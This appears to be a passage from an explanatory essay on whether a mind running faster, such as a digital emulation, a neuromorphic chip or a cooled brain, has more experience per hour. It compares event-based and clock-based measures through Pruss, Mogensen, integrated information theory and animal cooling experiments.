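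### Five minutes of pleasure in ten

Each measure has a strong intuition behind it. In *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2020) describes a case in which they conflict. He imagines that he is enjoying the video game Asteroids when the game and his brain both slow down. He would notice nothing, and he thinks the pleasure would be worth no more to him than before, even though it would take longer.

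But someone who has a steady, moderate pleasure for ten minutes seems to get about twice as much value from it as someone who has it for five. Running the player's whole life at half speed would turn five minutes of pleasure into ten. So slowing him down seems both to double the value of his pleasure and to leave it unchanged.

Pruss once hoped to avoid the problem by supposing that time comes in tiny indivisible units, but he now thinks this makes it worse, since ten minutes contain twice as many units as five. He suggests instead that the brain contains something like a clock, and that a pleasure occurs when the clock switches from one state to another while the brain is in some further state, which is not pleasurable by itself. Slowing the brain makes each switch take longer but does not change the number of switches, so if the value of the pleasure depends on that number, it stays the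 same.

This supplies a mechanism for the event measure, but it requires denying that anyone is ever in pleasure or pain at an instant. Each switch now takes twice as long, so a supporter of the clock measure could ask why it should not contain a longer pleasure. Pruss avoids the paradox by assuming that it doesn't, and he offers the idea as a toy model.

### What would the extra experience consist of?

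People who think that fast minds have more experience often say that an hour feels longer to such minds. Shulman and Bostrom relied on that idea when they counted the well-being of digital minds. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) asks what "feels longer" could mean, and whether a pain is worse if it feels longer but has the same intensity and lasts the same time by the clock. He thinks it is not, on any account of felt duration he finds plausible.

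Mistaken beliefs about time do not matter in themselves. Someone who is in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it lasted five. If felt duration matters, it must be part of the experience. But a mind that always runs fast would probably not feel that time was dragging, because its pace would be normal for it. Mogensen therefore looks at what changes in people when time seems to slow down, and asks whether a fast mind might always have more of whatever changes.

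The amount of experience per hour might depend on the speed of thought. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped had seemed like five minutes. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such reports by supposing that people in danger think faster and are aware that outside events are slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster relative to outside events.

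The example of the fast replica supports his view. If the replica watches our world through a camera, falling objects will seem to hang in the air. If it lives in a virtual world sped up to match it, events will seem to happen at the usual pace. Switching from the virtual world to the camera would change how fast events seem to it, but it would be odd if the switch also made its pain a thousand times worse.

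Another candidate is the number of separate "frames" in an experience. People who watch a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films, which suggests that vision may sample the scene at intervals. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that an event feels longer when the experience of it contains more frames. A mind with a thousand times as many frames per hour would then have a thousand times as much felt duration.

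Mogensen objects that a mind could in principle be continuous, with no frames. Counting frames would give absurd results for such a mind. If an unbroken stretch of consciousness counted as a single frame, eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse than one second of pain. So a supporter of counting frames needs to explain why dividing a pain into more frames makes it worse, and Mogensen considers two explanations.

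The first explanation is that a mind with more frames notices peaks that one with fewer frames blurs together. Suppose a pain alternates between 2 and 8, and a mind with long frames feels only the average, 5. If the badness of pain rises with the square of its intensity, two short frames contribute 4 + 64 = 68, while the blurred pain contributes 25 + 25 = 50 over the same period. But nobody knows whether blurred pains are averages, and the explanation doesn't apply to a pain that stays at 5 throughout.

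The second is that people might be conscious only in brief flashes, with unnoticed gaps between them. If each flash lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, packing the flashes closer together could fill more of the hour with pain, but only until the gaps have closed. The pain can grow by a factor of at most

(*x* + *y*) ÷ *x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

If flashes of experience last 20 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 80, experience per hour can increase at most fivefold. For a thousandfold increase to be possible, a person who is awake for 16 hours would have to be conscious for only 58 seconds of that time. As Mogensen points out, this explanation also relies on clock time, because the pain is worse only if it fills more of the hour.

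A supporter of the event measure can avoid the trouble with frames by measuring how far the process has got. The replica completes in an hour what a particular brain would complete in 1,000, and that comparison makes sense even if both processes are continuous. But it works only because there is a brain to compare the replica with. If a species had evolved to run at the replica's speed, with no slower original, "1,000 hours" would have no obvious meaning. Mogensen raises a similar worry about measuring the amount of thought in very different minds, which he likens to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

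### Simone's recorded life

Many people support the event measure with a thought experiment instead of a theory of felt duration. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Computers then simulate her whole life several times at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour, and another takes decades.

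Every run carries out the same computations. If those computations are enough for experience, every run also contains the same experiences in the same order, and the simulated Simone never notices how fast the computer is working. So it seems that no run is better or worse for her than any other, as far as her feelings go. Clock time would then be the wrong measure of how long her pleasures and pains last.

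Mogensen assumes for the sake of argument that experience is substrate neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what carries out the computation. A causal-powers theorist rejects that assumption. She thinks that all the simulations are equally good for Simone because none of them contains anyone, and that the case provides no evidence about how to measure a physical replica's experience. She still has to consider the arguments, because someone could tell the same story about physical replicas of Simone.

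One argument is that the runs are subjectively indistinguishable, and that experiences nobody could tell apart from the inside must be equally good or bad. To decide whether Simone could tell two runs apart, we have to say which moments in one correspond to which moments in the other. The runs are indistinguishable if we match moments by the stage Simone has reached, but easy to distinguish if we match them by the clock, because ten minutes after the start one Simone may be middle-aged and the other a newborn. Mogensen argues that each way of matching assumes the measure it is supposed to support.

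He then tries a neutral rule, on which two experiences are indistinguishable if there is any way at all of pairing up their moments so that the subject could not tell the members of a pair apart. To test it, he imagines a mind that comes into existence, feels a constant pain for one second and vanishes. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds. A second mind is exactly the same, except that its pain lasts two seconds. We can pair each moment *t* of the short pain with the moment

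*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

of the long one, so that the moment at half a second goes with the moment at one second. The paired moments feel the same, so the rule makes the two pains indistinguishable. But the two-second pain is surely worse. Indistinguishable pains, in this sense, need not be equally bad.

The example refutes that principle, but it is much weaker evidence against the event measure. At every moment, both minds feel a pain that fills the same few milliseconds. This suggests that the same process runs at the same speed in both minds and lasts twice as long in the second. If so, twice as much happens in the longer pain, and by the event measure the pain is also twice as bad. To separate the measures, an example would need a pain that lasts longer because the whole mind has slowed down, and many people share Pruss's intuition that nothing of value has changed in that case.

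The other argument for treating Simone's runs as equal is that they carry out identical computations. Computer scientists often describe computation with a Turing machine, an idealised device that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules. The description gives the order of the states but not how long each lasts. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the time it takes looks irrelevant.

Mogensen replies that the model's omission of timing doesn't show that timing is irrelevant to minds. Critics of the computational theory have long complained that mental processes happen in real time, which Turing machines leave out. Defenders usually answer that we can add timing to the model, and rarely that timing doesn't matter. Mogensen's reply is good, but it only removes a reason for ignoring clock time. Someone could add all the timings to the model and still think that Simone's slow toothache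 is no worse than her fast one.

### The same events at twice the speed

One reader of Mogensen's paper responded that the argument works without appealing to computation. Suppose two identical brains undergo the same physical events, but one goes through them in half the time, with signals travelling twice as fast and intervals between firings half as long. The reader thought that any plausible theory of consciousness should imply that both brains experience the same total amount of pleasure and pain.

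This version is more useful to a causal-powers theorist, since both brains have whatever powers brains have. Mogensen's complaint about Turing machines still applies if we treat the brains alike because their lists of physical events match, since such a list, like a Turing machine, omits how long things take. But a person can know exactly how long each brain takes and judge, without relying on that list, that the difference does not matter. That judgement is an intuition about value, and supporters of the clock measure have a conflicting intuition about ten minutes of pleasure.

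The same physical events also probably could not happen at twice the speed. Absolute temperature rises with the average energy of moving molecules, which rises with the square of their speed, so doubling the speed would quadruple the temperature. A brain works at about 310 kelvin and would be destroyed long before it reached 1,240 kelvin, or about 970 °C. A fast replica would have to use different materials or processes, and a biological naturalist could reasonably ask whether it would still produce experience.

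Relativity allows a brain to run slow without any change inside it. A brain passing us at 87% of the speed of light would take about two hours by our clocks to do what it does in one hour by a clock travelling with it. But the measures agree in this case too. Mogensen identifies the objective duration of a pain with the time on a clock that travels with the sufferer. That clock would show one hour, and an hour's worth of brain events would have occurred.

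Another comment on the Simone case is that lowering a processor's clock rate normally lengthens the pause between steps without slowing the signals themselves. Suppose the signals in a chip take 0.4 nanoseconds to settle after each tick. At two billion ticks a second, the next tick comes after 0.5 nanoseconds, so the chip waits for 0.1 nanoseconds. At two million ticks a second, it is active for the same 0.4 nanoseconds and then waits for 499.6 nanoseconds.

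If the chip produces experience only while it is active, the waiting is like dreamless sleep. The extra time in the slow run of Simone's life would then contain no experience, so people who judge that the slow and fast runs contain equal pain would be right even if clock time is the correct measure of pain. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that a view on which experience has such gaps could undermine his assumption that the slow run fills more time with experience.

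But the chip keeps its stored voltages while it waits. Mogensen mentions that consciousness might work like a modern screen, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it. If so, any experience the chip has would continue through the pauses. A causal-powers theorist would have to know whether experience comes from a physical change or from a physical state that can persist without changing. Searle's talk of neuron firings suggests change, but he never discussed the question.

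### Chips that behave like fast neurons

Engineers already build hardware that reproduces some of a neuron's physical behaviour at high speed. BrainScaleS, a family of neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chips from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits that follow the equations for a neuron's voltage. In its simplest form, the equation is

*C* × (rate of change of *V*) = *g* × (*E* − *V*) + *I*.

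*V* is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, *E* is its resting value, *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *g* is how easily the charge leaks away. When the input stops, the voltage returns to rest in roughly *C* ÷ *g*. A neuron with a capacity of 100 picofarads and a leak of 10 nanosiemens takes about 10 milliseconds. A circuit with a capacity of 2 picofarads and a leak of 200 nanosiemens takes about 10 microseconds, a thousand times faster.

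An ordinary computer would store *V* as a number and calculate how it changes. In a BrainScaleS circuit, *V* is a real voltage that rises and falls as charge flows in and leaks out. The current generation of chips runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. This speed comes from the physical properties of the circuits. Because the voltages change continuously, nobody can slow the chip down by inserting pauses between the steps of a calculation.

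A single chip of this generation has only 512 neuron circuits, so how much it might experience per hour is not yet a practical concern. The circuits copy a neuron's electrical behaviour but leave out the release of chemicals, the metabolism and the self-repair, so Seth and Block would both have reason to doubt that the chip could be conscious. Searle left open whether silicon could have the right causal powers, so for him a much larger chip of this kind would be a serious candidate for consciousness, while a faster laptop would not.

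The chip makes the choice of measure less hypothetical for anyone who thinks physical electrical activity produces experience. A brain-sized machine built this way would have that activity, a thousand times faster, so someone with this view could not reply that the speed was only simulated.

### How IIT picks a timescale

Unlike most causal-powers views, integrated information theory has a rule about time. According to the theory, every experience is definite, including in its pace. Tononi and Koch write that an experience spans about a hundred milliseconds, and that nobody has an additional experience lasting a few milliseconds or several hours. Under the theory, a physical system must therefore have a single timescale that counts toward its experience.

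We can describe the same system as updating every minute, second, millisecond or microsecond. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa, Findlay and colleagues (2022) say that the timescale that counts is the one at which the system has the most integrated information, that is, the one at which it would lose most if divided.

For example, suppose the two lamps in the swap circuit exchange states every 30 milliseconds. Over a single millisecond between exchanges, each lamp stays as it is, so cutting the connection between them loses nothing. Over 30 milliseconds, each lamp's new state depends entirely on the other lamp, so the cut loses one bit. Over 60 milliseconds, the lamps exchange states twice and end up where they started, so the cut again appears to lose nothing. Over 90 milliseconds, they have swapped again, but if the circuit makes occasional errors, these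 accumulate and the connection looks weaker than it does over 30 milliseconds, which is therefore the winning timescale.

IIT does not set a fixed duration for an experience. If the same circuit ran a thousand times faster, the timescale at which its integrated information is highest would fall from 30 milliseconds to 30 microseconds. The same should hold for a physical replica of a brain, provided that all its parts speed up by the same factor.

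In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) apply the theory to the feeling that time flows. When we hear a tune, we seem to hear the last few notes together, with the earlier ones slipping away. They suggest that this feeling comes from chains of neurons connected more strongly in one direction than the other. In their example, seven units hold a trace of the last 210 milliseconds of sound, and each unit covers an instant of about 30 milliseconds. They assume these figures for illustration. The 30 milliseconds comes from experiments on perception, not from a calculation of the brain's integrated information, which nobody can yet perform.

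On their account, the whole structure of causes and effects exists at once, and its shape makes the present feel extended and flowing. The experience does not unfold as clock time passes. The fast replica's units would cover 210 microseconds of sound instead of 210 milliseconds, but the structure would have the same shape, so the replica's present should feel as long as ours.

Whether the replica gets more of these presents in an hour than the brain depends on which ones we count. A brain that updates every 30 milliseconds does so 120,000 times an hour, and the replica would do so 120 million times. But Comolatti and colleagues also say that, in principle, a new structure exists at every tick of clock time, however fine, and that neighbouring structures are nearly identical. The brain and the replica therefore have the same number in an hour if we count every structure, while the replica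 has a thousand times as many if we count only those that differ appreciably.

*Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of IIT, describes the theory's measure of quantity, Φ, as the overall amount or level of consciousness. A high Φ means a lot of consciousness at a given time. Calculating an amount per hour requires choosing whether to multiply by clock time or by the number of updates, and neither Φ nor IIT's rule for choosing a timescale settles which to use.

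Computational functionalists also need a timescale. Kanai and Ma left open which level of a system to analyse, and the same question applies to time.

### Cooling a bird's song

Researchers can slightly change how fast living brain tissue works by changing its temperature. Male zebra finches repeat a learned song almost identically each time, which makes changes in timing easy to measure. In 2008 the neuroscientists Michael Long and Michale Fee reported that cooling a region of the birds' brains called HVC slowed the song by up to 45%. The slowing affected both the shortest sounds and the song's overall length, while the sounds themselves changed only slightly. Cooling RA, the region that receives HVC's signals, had no observable effect on the timing.

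In 2023, Monteiro and colleagues used the same method on rats that had learned to report whether the interval between two tones was long or short. Cooling the striatum, a region deep in the brain, made its patterns of activity unfold more slowly, and the rats became more likely to call a given interval short. Warming had the opposite effects. Their movements did not speed up and slow down in the same way, so the temperature seems to have affected the decision more than the muscles.

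These experiments are good evidence that the speed of particular brain regions controls the timing of particular behaviour, but they are not evidence that the animals had more or less experience. The finches sang slowly, but the rest of their brains stayed at roughly the usual temperature, and their hearing may have carried on at the usual pace. The rats judged how long an interval was, and Mogensen's example of the six-minute pain shows that a judgement about duration can change without the experience changing.

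Cooling an entire human brain would not settle the matter either, even if a doctor could safely halve its speed. After an hour-long lecture, the patient might say that it had seemed to last half an hour. Supporters of both measures would have expected this report. Those who favor the event measure would conclude that she had half an hour of experience, and those who favor the clock measure would conclude that she had an hour of it and underestimated its length.

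### A thousandfold speed-up on each view

The table compares a digital emulation with a physical replica, each running at 1,000 times the speed of a brain for one hour of clock time. It assumes that the emulation has the organisation that computational functionalism requires for experience, that the replica has both the right organisation and the right causal powers, and that neither loses experience by running fast. For the clock measure, it also assumes that experience fills the hour without gaps. On IIT, the emulation's hardware might have a trace of experience, which the table counts as zero.

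| System | What experience depends on | Hours of experience, event measure | Hours of experience, clock measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation | Computation | 1,000 | 1 |
| Digital emulation | Causal powers | 0 | 0 |
| Physical replica | Computation | 1,000 | 1 |
| Physical replica | Causal powers | 1,000 | 1 |
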